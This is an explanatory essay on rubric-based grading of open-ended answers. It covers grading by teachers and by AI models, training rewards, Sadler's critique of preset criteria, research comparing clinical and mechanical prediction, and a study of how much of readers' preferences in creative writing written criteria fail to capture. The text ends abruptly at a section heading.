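# Judgment lost when open-ended answers are graded against enumerated criteria

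## How an open-ended answer is graded against a list

Rubric-based grading marks an answer by checking it against a written list of requirements, the rubric, and combining the results into a score. Teachers have long used it for essays and other work that no answer key can cover. AI researchers adopted it, first to compare language models (the systems behind chatbots) and then to train them. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace this history in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. A list makes marking cheaper and easier to check, but it also settles in advance what can earn credit, so the score leaves out any strength that nobody thought to list. For example, a story may depend on an image that no marker foresaw, or a consultant's best advice may be to drop the plan.

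The difficulty arises with open-ended tasks, which have several different answers of similar merit. "Write a metaphor about time" is open-ended, while "What is 17 times 23?" is closed because it has one right answer. People often give chatbots open-ended tasks. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had a model sort 37,426 short English messages to GPT-4, and it classified 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. Creative writing was the largest category of open-ended request, at 58%, and 15% asked for ideas or brainstorming.

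*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of scientific ability from OpenAI, includes both kinds of task. Answers in its olympiad half are a number, a formula or a short phrase, which a grader can match against a key. Its research half contains problems that should take a scientist at least three to five hours. No key would work for these, so each is graded against a ten-point list. Wang and colleagues gave the research half extra rounds of review, partly because they consider lists a newer and less precise way to grade.

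### Criteria, weights and the people who write them

A criterion is one requirement on the list, and its weight is the number of points it carries. Most lists in current AI work use what Chen and colleagues call atomic criteria, where the grader judges only whether the response does something, not how well it does it.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical list. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood. An answer earns 5 points for applying the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, 3 for showing the arithmetic, 3 for using the patient's data, and 2 for interpreting one of the blood values. The last item is a "pitfall" with a weight of −1, for failing to mention the danger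 of correcting too fast.

Experts write some of these lists. Chen and colleagues, who call the cost of this approach prohibitive, report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations. It is cheaper to have a language model write the list from a reference answer, a solution that someone has already judged good. Gunjal and colleagues did this for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with an average of 7.5 criteria each.

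A reference answer can contain little to base a list of criteria on. One science question in their collection asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and its reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol. The model produced seven criteria from that sentence and the question. One awards 4 points for explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", a word in the question that is presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

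Two competent people can also write quite different lists from the same material. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested models on 615 questions from business-school cases. A pipeline drew up a list of criteria for each question from the instructor's own solution. For ten of the questions, three trained annotators wrote their own lists before they saw the automatic ones. Their lists averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two for the same question differed in length by 3.6 criteria on average. On one case, the three annotators' scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Ten questions is a small sample, and the annotators found every automatic list they reviewed at least mainly acceptable. Still, several lists can each look reasonable and give the same answer very different marks.

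### Three ways to arrive at a mark

Under summed scoring the grader, a person or more often another language model, marks each criterion separately and adds up the weighted results:

R = Σ (wᵢ × mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight keeps R between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable between questions with long and short lists. Gunjal and colleagues call this method explicit aggregation. To handle negative weights, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) divides by the sum of the positive weights only, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1.

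Grading can involve other rules besides adding up points. *FrontierScience* counts seven points out of ten as a success. Patel and colleagues report partial credit alongside a stricter figure, the share of questions on which an answer meets every criterion. The two can differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit and 49.6% on the stricter measure.

Summing or averaging remains the default, according to Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, and it assumes that an answer meeting more criteria should rank higher. Even if that assumption is accepted, they found that the criteria's effective weights can differ from the listed ones when a model grader returns a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. Each weight is in effect multiplied by the gap between the grader's usual score for answers that meet the criterion and its usual score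 for answers that miss it. A grader that is more certain about figures than about tone will therefore count figures for more, even if the list gives both the same points. In one of their tests, the summed scores put 99% of pairs in the right order when this distortion favored the better answer, and 86% when it favored the worse one.

The second method is overall, or holistic, scoring, in which the grader gives the whole answer one mark, often from 1 to 10. The grader may or may not see the list. Gunjal and colleagues tried both and got their best models when the grader saw the list.

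Comparative judgment requires less of the grader, who only has to say which of two answers is better. Many such choices add up to a ranking. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, more often on law and science than on the arts. So this method has no perfect standard either, and a model that matched the experts' choices nine times in ten would agree with them more often than they agree with one another. Lists and comparisons can also be combined, as in some of the systems reviewed in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), where the grader sees two answers and decides which better satisfies the criteria.

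### The bakery example

Suppose the owner of a busy bakery asks how to open a second shop. Someone has drawn up a sensible list of five criteria, worth twelve points in total, for grading the advice.

The first answer is a conventional plan that covers the neighborhood, projected costs, hiring and risks, but not where the money will come from. The second answer starts from the owner's own account that the shop sells out by ten each morning because its oven is too small. A larger oven would bring in most of the sales the owner hopes to get from a second shop, at a fraction of the price. The answer advises against opening the second shop, sets out the costs and risks to support that advice, and covers nothing else on the list.

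| Criterion | Weight | Conventional plan | Advice not to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market analysis | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cost projection | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Staffing | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Financing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Risks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 10 (0.83) | 5 (0.42) |

An experienced adviser prefers the second answer, which could save the owner from an expensive mistake. But it scores far lower against the list because its best quality is an unlisted merit, something that improves the answer and that no criterion mentions.

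The conventional plan meets both of the criteria that the second answer meets and two more, so it scores higher under any set of positive weights. Requiring an answer to meet every criterion would not put the second answer ahead either, because both would fail. To reverse the order, the list needs a new criterion, such as "considers whether the owner should open a second shop at all". The conventional plan leads by five points, so that criterion would have to be worth more than five, well above anything now on the list. Somebody would have had to think of the point beforehand and guess that it mattered more than the market or the costs.

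Answers with the same total can differ in other ways too. An answer with only market analysis and financing would also score 5 out of 12, though it would share no listed content with the advice not to open. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of met criteria can earn the same reward. The list can miss faults as well as merits. Patel and colleagues caution that their grading does not check an answer for false or unsupported statements outside the criteria.

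### From score to training reward

The same score can serve as the reward in training, the number that training tries to raise. Gunjal and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to each question, sixteen in their case, and a grader scores each one against the list. The procedure then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely, in proportion to the size of the result. If four answers to the bakery owner score 10, 9, 8 and 5 out of 12, the average is 8 and the adjusted values are about +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. The largest adjustment is against the answer that scored 5, which advised the owner not to open. Over thousands of questions, these adjustments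 move the model toward whatever earns points on the list.

### Why people grade with lists anyway

The first reason usually given for grading against a list is consistency. Two people who each mark an essay out of ten may be judging different things, and a shared list at least directs them to the same ones. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which human graders agreed more when they shared a list, or when they answered yes-or-no questions instead of using graded scales.

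The evidence is weaker for model graders. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained one small model with five different graders and found that the choice of grader alone produced a substantial spread in scores. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models grade news summaries, identified the criteria they disagreed on most, and had one of the five rewrite those criteria more clearly. Agreement among the graders rose by 0.069, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Breaking the original guidelines into a list, before any rewriting, had slightly lowered agreement among the graders, from 0.577 to 0.556.

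Lists also give reasons that a person can inspect. The bakery owner can see from a marked list that the plan has no financing in it, which a bare score of 0.83 wouldn't show. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is mostly a critique of summed rewards, but it acknowledges that lists have this advantage over a single opaque score. Developers value lists because they, like the owner, can see which part of the work went wrong.

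Grading with models is also cheap. In Han and Kim's experiment, five models completed 129,770 gradings in about a day for $237, or roughly a fifth of a cent each. A panel of business advisers could not come close to that speed or price, and training a model can require that many gradings. Price alone does not favor lists, since a model can give overall marks just as fast. But a list divides the grading into narrow questions that a small, inexpensive model has some chance of answering correctly.

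The remaining reason is distrust of the grader, which is much older than language models. Prendergast and Topel (1996) analyzed firms that rely on supervisors' opinions because they rarely have objective measures of performance. Supervisors can then reward favorites, and one remedy is to tie pay and promotion to bureaucratic rules. In an earlier version, *Favoritism in Organizations*, Topel and Prendergast (1993) noted that firms adopt such rules even though everyone knows they will sometimes give the wrong result. A grading list involves a similar tradeoff because it takes discretion away from good graders as well as biased ones.

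Model graders that give one overall mark tend to favor length and certain styles, so a long, polished answer can gain points without giving better advice. Length and polish have less influence when the grader has to find a specific item, such as the cost projection, before awarding its 3 points. A list doesn't remove bias entirely, though. Chen and colleagues cite work in which model graders favored answers from their own model family even under fully objective criteria, passing answers that had failed a criterion at rates of up to 50%.

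## What an experienced judge does that a list does not

Taking discretion away from graders does harm only if some of them would have used it well. Discretion is permission to decide, and a supervisor who gives a friend the top rating uses it without judgment. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) describes a qualitative judgment as one that a person makes directly and that nobody could turn into a procedure for non-experts. A grader's judgment, then, is the skill of seeing how good a particular answer is, even one unlike any the grader has met before.

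Judgment also differs from taste. An editor who dislikes ghost stories can still recognize an excellent one and point to the passages that make it excellent.

Noise is hard to separate from judgment, because a careless mark looks the same as a careful one. One way to detect it is to have the same people grade the same work twice. Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, describe a 1930 experiment in which 61 teachers marked the same history and geography answers twice, eleven weeks apart. For most of the assignments, only about a quarter of the teachers gave the same mark both times. Much of that variation was presumably noise, and a list that removed it would lose nothing of value.

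### Where a list goes wrong and where the grader does

A grader who applies the bakery list without a mistake still gives the advice not to open a second shop only 0.42, for two reasons. The list has no criterion for the answer's main merit, the discovery that the oven is what limits sales. The answer also loses points for lacking a staffing plan and a market analysis, which it would need only if it recommended opening a shop. Dropping those two criteria for this answer would raise its score to 5 out of 7, or 0.71. The conventional plan would still win with 0.83, because the discovery about the oven would still earn nothing.

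A sum can also fail when every merit is on the list and the weights are sensible. Suppose a detective story can have a narrator who lies, a plot that depends on a small physical clue, or both. Each feature alone makes the story 4 points better, but together they make it 10 points better, because the reader has to work out what the clue means in spite of the narrator. If each criterion carries 4 points, a story with both features gets 8 points instead of 10, and no other pair of weights scores all three cases correctly. The list's author could add a criterion for the combination, but six criteria already form 15 pairs, as Sadler points out, and 42 larger groups.

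Finally, the grader may misread a criterion, for instance by giving the conventional plan credit for financing because it mentions a bank. This is a grading error, not an argument against lists, and clearer wording or a second grader can fix it. But even a flawless grader can't give credit for a merit that the list leaves out.

### Sadler's argument

Sadler, an education researcher then at Griffith University in Brisbane, was writing about university work such as essays, design projects and clinical consultations. His case against grading by preset criteria rests on five premises:

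1. For some tasks there is no single best response, and it takes several criteria to explain why a response is good.
2. Each response has a true level of quality, which both list grading and overall grading try to estimate.
3. Any list short enough to use omits criteria that matter for some responses, including a few that nobody can put into words.
4. Criteria interact, and their importance varies from one response to the next, so a fixed sum misrepresents how they combine.
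5. An overall judgment, properly made, can take in both the omitted criteria and the interactions.

Sadler concludes that grading a work as a whole and grading it against a list of criteria would give many works different grades even if graders made no mistakes, and that the overall grade would be more accurate because it takes more into account. His argument excludes tasks where the criteria cover everything that quality means, such as producing a solution method that only has to be correct, efficient and robust. He also concedes that the faults of lists do not by themselves justify overall grading.

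His evidence is six anomalies that he discussed with university teachers in many fields. The bakery examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from his article.

| What Sadler observed | How it might look with the bakery advice |
|---|---|
| Graders form an overall view first and fill in the criteria afterward | An adviser decides that a plan deserves 8 out of 12, then spreads 8 points over the list |
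| The total contradicts the grader's view of the whole | The conventional plan scores 0.83, and the adviser thinks it mediocre |
| A decisive merit emerges on reading that is not on the list, or that the grader cannot name | The adviser is won over by the point about the oven |
| Criteria that looked separate run together | After marking costs and financing, the adviser finds little left to mark under risks |
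| Different graders use different lists for the same kind of work | Another adviser's list includes location and timing but not staffing |
| Graders agree on the total and disagree on its parts | Two advisers both give 7, one for market, staffing and risks, the other for costs, staffing and financing |

Graders agree on totals partly because of arithmetic. Many combinations of marks add up to a middling total and very few to a top one, so two graders can give the same middling grade while disagreeing about most of the work.

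When the total conflicted with their overall view, many of the teachers trusted the overall view and adjusted the marks on individual criteria until the total matched it. Some felt uneasy about this and were reluctant to mention it to students or colleagues. But the adjustment protects their judgment, because an essay they consider excellent still gets an excellent grade, whatever the original marks added up to. A program that adds up separate yes-or-no marks for each criterion has no equivalent step. Summed scoring may therefore lose more when nobody corrects the total than teachers' experience with lists suggests.

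### Whether there is a true grade to miss

Sadler admits that assuming a true level of quality begs a question, and studies of teachers' marking give some reason to doubt that such a level exists. Jönsson and Balan describe a study from 1912 in which 142 English teachers marked the same two papers out of 100. One paper received marks from 60 to 97 and the other from 50 to 97. Nearly a century later, teachers with special training in assessing writing gave marks from 50 to 93 in a similar test.

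In their own experiment, Jönsson and Balan randomly assigned 24 Swedish teachers to two ways of grading four 12-year-old pupils, each of whom had completed four pieces of writing in English as a foreign language. In what they call the analytic condition, thirteen teachers received the work in four batches over a semester, graded each piece as it came and then gave each pupil a final grade. The other eleven saw all sixteen pieces at once and gave only final grades. Jönsson and Balan then compared every possible pair of teachers within each group.

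| Agreement on final grades | Graded each piece first | Final grade only |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of teachers compared | 91 | 55 |
| Exactly the same grade | 66.2% | 45.9% |
| Same grade or one step apart | 94% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 0.602 | 0.405 |
| Rank correlation | 0.973 | 0.943 |

"Analytic" has an unusual meaning in this experiment. The teachers split the work by assignment, not by criterion, and nobody added up points from a list. They also had a semester to get used to the tasks, while the other group had one sitting. The experiment supports breaking a large judgment into smaller ones, but it doesn't show that lists make graders more consistent, because it didn't compare summed scoring with overall scoring.

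The rank correlations matter more for Sadler's premise. Teachers in both groups put the four pupils in nearly the same order and gave similar reasons, but they disagreed about where one grade ends and the next begins. Four pupils of differing ability are not hard to rank, so the correlations probably overstate how well teachers agree. They still suggest a modest definition of "true" quality as the order on which competent judges converge. By that definition, a list loses judgment when its scores reverse an order that those judges agree on. Researchers can test for this without deciding what mark out of 100 an essay deserves.

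Lists have a mixed record on consistency. Jönsson and Balan cite a 2007 review in which most assessments with rubrics fell short of acceptable reliability. A later review was more favorable, provided the criteria were clear and the graders well trained.

### How much a short list leaves out

The premise that lists are incomplete is hard to dispute. Published lists for grading essays usually have between six and twelve criteria, and Sadler once collected more than fifty from such lists without finding them all. Under his demanding test, a list is good enough only if nobody can find or invent an outstanding work that fails to excel on some criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion and still not good. The bakery list fails the first half of this test.

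One misjudged answer does not show that a list is useless, however. A list that misjudges one answer in a thousand may be worth using, and one that misjudges every tenth answer probably isn't. Sadler gives no rate, writing that his argument depends only on the existence of conflicts between the two methods, not on how often they occur in either direction. His argument therefore shows that the methods are not equivalent, but not which one a school or an AI developer should use.

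Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, extracted 93 passages from 27 publications critical of rubrics and looked for the evidence behind each complaint. With a few exceptions, they found the evidence "neither direct nor strong", and several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Campbell and Bokhove, in *Revitalising rubrics*, apply this finding to Sadler. According to their account of the review, the complaints that no list is complete and that some criteria are hard to put into words come mostly from his article, whose evidence is mainly anecdotal.

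This is a fair description of how Sadler worked. But a more rigorous 2011 study by Bloxham and colleagues, which Campbell and Bokhove mention in reply, found that university markers tend to judge the whole work first and bring in the criteria afterward, which supports the first of Sadler's anomalies. Much of the defense of rubrics concerns their use as feedback, where a pupil reads the criteria and revises the work with no grade at stake. Campbell and Bokhove report that most of the remaining criticisms disappear in that setting. Those criticisms still apply when the score decides a grade or serves as the reward in training.

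The claim that some criteria cannot be put into words can mean two things. One is that some merits have no name yet because the kind of work is new, and critics may name them in time. The other is stronger. Sadler suggests, following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, that people can learn to recognize certain qualities only through experience and could never state them, even in principle. Teachers' reports cannot establish this stronger claim, because a grader who cannot name a quality today may be able to next year. Researchers can, however, measure how much of people's shared preference current written criteria fail to predict. In creative writing, this shortfall is called the articulability gap.

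### Whether experts know their own weights

Whoever writes a list of criteria has to decide beforehand how much each one counts. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) compared such decisions with what graders did. Markers in one British university department gave 3,436 exam essays an overall percentage, as they always had, and also recorded a level for each of seven criteria. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicted the overall mark from the seven levels, and calculated how much each criterion contributed to the prediction.

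Three experienced members of staff had said that critical thinking should carry 50% of the weight in the second year of the degree and 60% in the third, when students should be doing more of it. In the marks themselves, it accounted for 32% and 31%. Knowledge of the subject and its literature accounted for slightly more than half in both years, compared with the 45% and 35% that the staff expected.

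These figures are approximate. Five pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.7, so it is hard to say how much each criterion contributed. The correlations also fit Sadler's remark that criteria overlap in use. The markers may also have chosen the levels to match a mark they had already settled on. Still, a gap of nearly thirty points in the third year is large, and a list with the staff's weights would have ranked some essays differently than the department's markers did.

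This result could count against either side. If the markers were right, three experts who knew the course well still wrote down the wrong weights, which supports Sadler. But the markers may instead have been rewarding students for reciting the literature while believing that they rewarded thought, a fault that the overall marks hid and a list would have exposed. The researchers lean toward the second reading and note that claims for the validity of overall marking remain unsubstantiated. The department later replaced overall marks with a formula.

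The study's decision trees alone are weak evidence that criteria interact in graders' judgments. In the trees, coverage of literature first separates stronger essays from weaker ones, and other criteria matter afterward. This resembles a grader who requires a minimum on one point before considering the rest, but a decision tree splits the data at thresholds however the graders were thinking.

### Formulas that predict better than experts

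A much larger body of research bears on Sadler's last premise, that a properly made overall judgment can capture what the list omits. Psychologists have compared two ways of combining information about a person since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book on the subject. Grove and Meehl define both in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). In the clinical method, a person thinks the evidence over informally, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer. Adding up scores against a list closely resembles the mechanical method.

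The equation can be simple. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, defended formulas with unoptimized weights, including equal weights. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells one of Dawes's examples, which predicts whether a couple is happy by comparing how often they have sex with how often they argue. This comparison correctly classified 40 of the 42 couples in one set of data. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued.

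*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed studies on human health and behavior and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average than clinical ones. The mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

The gap is wider in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of applicants for jobs and university places. In each study, experts and a formula predicted how applicants would do from broadly the same information, though the experts often had more. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and result, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

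| What they predicted | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Success in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grade average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues explain the experts' losses with the lens model, a framework that separates several ingredients of a forecast. One is how well any weighted sum of the information could predict the result (Rₑ). Another is how close the expert's usual weights come to the best ones (G), and a third is how consistently the expert applies those usual weights (Rₛ). A fourth, C, measures any accurate insight the expert has beyond the weighted sum. When C is zero, the expert's accuracy is simply

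accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Suppose a formula's predictions could reach a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome. An expert whose usual weights are nearly ideal (G = 0.9) but who applies them with a consistency of only 0.7 would reach 0.9 × 0.44 × 0.7, or about 0.28. The 0.9 and 0.7 are invented, but they show how inconsistency alone can account for much of a gap as large as the one for job performance. Inconsistency also explains why a formula that copies an expert's own average weights tends to predict better than the expert, since the formula applies those weights the same way every time.

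C is the number that matters most for Sadler. An expert who noticed a relevant strength outside the formula, or saw that two traits together meant more than either alone, would have a C above zero. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small, which means that experts' constant departures from their own rule seldom help.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found a similar pattern among managers filling real vacancies. They studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs and let managers overrule its recommendations. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who appeared to overrule the test more often made worse hires on average, as measured by how long the hires stayed (NBER, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*). If the managers had mostly been acting on something the test missed, overruling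 it should have improved their results.

The hiring study measures managers' discretion, though, and an override can come from favoritism or haste as easily as from insight. An average can also hide a minority of managers who overruled the test for good reasons. Length of stay is a narrow measure, since an excellent employee may leave early for a better job. Even so, the study's results are a reason to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants graders to overrule a list whenever they feel strongly.

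### Predicting a result and appraising a work

Sadler knew of this research and gave three reasons why it does not apply to grading. The criteria for an essay are not measurements like a test score. People choose the weights instead of estimating them from data. No later event, such as a graduation or a diagnosis, shows whether the grade was right.

The first two reasons give little support to overall grading. If anything, they count against lists, which look like tested formulas but haven't been tested. Arbitrary weights are also less damaging than they sound. Sadler himself notes that in some settings researchers replaced the estimated weights with equal or even random ones and lost little accuracy. Changing the weights matters much less when strong answers tend to do well on most criteria than it does for an answer that is brilliant in one respect and weak in the others.

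The missing outcome is a serious difference, because without one nobody can show that a formula grades stories better than an experienced editor, or that the editor grades them better. The premise that a proper overall judgment captures more therefore remains a claim about what such a judgment could do. Sadler acknowledges that overall judgment often goes wrong in practice. He lists graders who are harsher on a middling essay after a run of good ones, who become more lenient as they work through the pile, and who let a student's personality or race affect the mark. He doubts that marking one criterion at a time removes these faults.

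The two kinds of task are less distinct than his reply implies. Dawes notes that one outcome in the studies Meehl reviewed was professors' ratings of students who had just finished a doctorate. The job performance figures from Kuncel and colleagues also come from supervisors' ratings. In both cases the formula was predicting another person's judgment. A list of criteria can be tested the same way, by checking how well its scores predict which of two stories a panel of good readers will prefer.

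But the professor and the supervisor had watched someone work, often for years, before giving a rating. The expert who made the forecast often had plenty of information too, including tests, interviews and practical exercises, but much of what would decide the outcome had not happened yet. A reader who has finished a story may still be tired or prejudiced, but has seen the whole story and is not guessing about the future. The near-zero values of C come from forecasting, so they don't directly estimate what an experienced reader notices in a finished text.

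Strategy advice and research plans can only partly be checked against outcomes. The bakery owner will eventually know whether the larger oven paid for itself, but not what would have happened with a second shop. A laboratory can carry out a research plan to see whether it works, but this is too expensive for most grading. Graders in these fields are partly forecasting, so anyone who relies on a single adviser's verdict should worry about the poor record of experts who trusted their overall impressions.

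The finding about inconsistency still applies to grading, because a developer can test for inconsistency without a known outcome. They can give a story to the same grader twice, or to several graders, and average the marks if they differ. Averaging removes much of the noise that a formula removes, and it keeps whatever the graders reliably see.

Formulas also depend on someone deciding what to measure. The formulas that Kuncel and colleagues reviewed used test scores, interview ratings and the results of practical exercises, and many of those numbers came from people watching and listening. Kuncel and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that people are good at gathering information and worse at combining it. For grading, that is a reason to let a fixed rule do the adding, but only after someone has read the answer and noted what is unusual about it. A list fixed in advance decides what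 to note before anyone has seen the answer, when nobody can know that the oven matters.

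## Creative writing: what readers prefer and the criteria miss

Readers often agree that a story is good before any of them can explain why. If written criteria captured everything behind that agreement, a grader who applied them could predict readers' choices as well as any other method. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2.8 million texts from seven fields: fiction, humor, journalism, law, academic research, mathematics and software. Each text has a record of how people received it, such as an editor's decision or a vote count. The records contain 317 million judgments, but only 16 million are individual decisions, reviews or votes, and the rest are totals.

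They built 42 tasks from these records. In each task, a predictor has to distinguish the texts people favored from those they passed over. Some of the choices came from gatekeepers, such as a publisher accepting a manuscript, some from experts picking a few winners, and some from crowds voting. People made these choices in the ordinary course of work or leisure, not for a study. The choices are therefore realistic, but votes also reflect influences other than the text, such as the hour a story was posted.

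### Three ways to predict a choice

The simplest predictor consists only of computer programs. For stories, one program estimates the shape of the plot from the paragraphing and the density of verbs.

The criteria predictor adds written criteria to these programs. A language model reads each story and marks whether it meets each criterion fully, partly or not at all. The most useful criteria for stories included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, a rhythm that holds when read aloud, and small tensions that keep the reader turning pages.

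The trained model is a language model that learned directly from the texts and the choices, with or without the marks on the criteria. It can pick up any pattern that separates favored texts from the rest, even one that nobody could describe.

The criteria predictor has an advantage over ordinary summed scoring because a statistical model learned from earlier choices how much each criterion should count. A list whose author had to guess the weights would probably predict readers' choices less well.

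Spangher and colleagues compare the predictors by a measure called AUC. Take one favored story and one that readers passed over, both at random. AUC is the probability that the predictor gives the favored story the higher score, so a coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. The articulability gap is the difference between two of these figures:

articulability gap = AUC(trained model) − AUC(criteria predictor)

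To compare tasks, they divide the gap between the trained model and the criteria predictor by the trained model's lead over a coin toss, which they call the shared preference. On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people answer story ideas with short stories, the trained model reached 0.792 and the criteria predictor 0.665. The gap of 0.127 is 43% of the trained model's lead of 0.292.

### How wide the gap is in fiction

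The gaps were widest in creative writing and academic peer review, at 34% to 39% of shared preference. In software, mathematics, law and journalism, the criteria typically captured 85% or more. They also captured about 85% of the shared preference in votes on jokes, although Spangher and colleagues had expected humor to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

The average for fiction hides large differences between tasks. The last column here follows from the other figures.

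| Who decided | Programs | Programs and criteria | Trained model | Gap as share of shared preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers voting on r/WritingPrompts | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |
| Readers following serials on RoyalRoad | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.699 | 34% |
| A publisher accepting novels from Kindle Scout | 0.612 | 0.744 | 0.792 | 16% |
| Guest editors choosing the Wigleaf Top 50 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | none |
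| Moderators removing posts from four forums | 0.551 | 0.606 | 0.889 | 73% |

The Kindle Scout result rests on 726 novels, and the true value for the trained model could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.94. The moderators were enforcing the rules of four different communities, not judging literary merit. The r/WritingPrompts task is the most informative because it has 96,080 stories, half of which readers favored, and the favored stories are not longer on average than the others.

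Part of the trained model's success could come from features that have nothing to do with quality. Spangher and colleagues identified 70 such features, including blank lines and the amount of dialogue punctuation, and subtracted the part of the model's scores that those features could explain. The model's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737. The criteria predictor's AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and was leveling off near 0.668. That leaves a gap of about 0.07 between the two, or 29% of the shared preference that remained after this adjustment.

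The correction probably removes some real quality too, because a feature like length can go with better writing. After the correction, the trained model was still ahead of the criteria on only three of thirteen tasks, including r/WritingPrompts. Spangher and colleagues regard the other ten as uninformative, not as evidence against a gap. That is a fair reading of a deliberately harsh test, but it leaves weaker evidence for a gap in every field than for a gap on this forum.

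### Whether better criteria would close it

The researchers searched extensively for criteria, which weakens the objection that they failed to find the right ones. They drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guides and community rules, and used four automatic methods to find more. In one method, they showed a language model some favored and unfavored texts, asked what distinguished them, and then showed it the texts that the resulting criteria misjudged.

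To estimate the value of criteria that nobody found, they borrowed a technique from ecology called capture-recapture. An ecologist who keeps netting new species knows that many remain uncaught, while one who nets only familiar species can suppose that few do. The same reasoning applies to rounds of proposed criteria. If μ is the share of the latest proposals that are new, and G is how much the search has improved the predictor, then

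value still to be found ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

For r/WritingPrompts, 37% of the last round's proposals were new and the search had raised AUC by 0.015, so the limit is 0.015 × 0.37 / 0.63, or about 0.009. The search kept finding new criteria, but they barely improved AUC. The formula assumes that a search finds the valuable criteria early. A single overlooked criterion could violate that assumption, but to close the gap alone it would have to raise AUC by 22 times as much as the best round of searching did.

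The evidence for this limit is mixed. Spangher and colleagues checked the formula by cutting searches short and comparing its prediction with what the remaining rounds found. They report in the main text that the limit held at all 30 cut-off points, but in the appendix they count only 18, with most of the failures early in a search. Adding criteria from other published discovery methods also raised the AUC on r/WritingPrompts from 0.665 to 0.703, about four times the improvement that the formula allowed. The formula estimates only what one search process would still find if it continued, rather than everything that people could put into words.

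Spangher and colleagues accordingly raised their ceiling for the criteria on this task to 0.712, which is 0.08 below the trained model's uncorrected score but only 0.025 below its corrected score. The gap on the best-documented fiction task is therefore roughly a tenth to two-fifths of shared preference, depending on which estimates one trusts.

To test whether the criteria were right but badly worded, the researchers had a language model criticize and rewrite each one until the marks stopped improving. They judged the marks by their consistency, not by whether they predicted votes. The rewording added at most 0.05 on any task.

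Weak graders are a more serious worry. Five language models marked the same 45 criteria on the same stories, and the AUC ranged from 0.619 for the weakest to 0.660 for the strongest. The programs alone scored 0.612, so the weakest grader gained almost nothing from the criteria. Spangher and colleagues estimate that an ideal grader would change the result by at most 0.031 on any task, and combining seven graders on two question-and-answer tasks added only about 0.005. But scores on the stories rose with the grader's ability, and the strongest grader was an open model with 31 billion parameters, so a much more capable one might gain more from a criterion such as "rhythm holds" than this estimate allows.

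The paper acknowledges that no novelist or fiction editor wrote a list of criteria for the study, so the gap was measured only for criteria that programs collected or generated. Two people also compared texts on which the trained model and the criteria disagreed most with texts on which they agreed. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. These are easy to name, but nothing the two readers noticed closed more than 0.025 of the gap. To apply a criterion such as "the idea is new", a grader needs to know what other writers have already done.

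### Two stories about a necromancer

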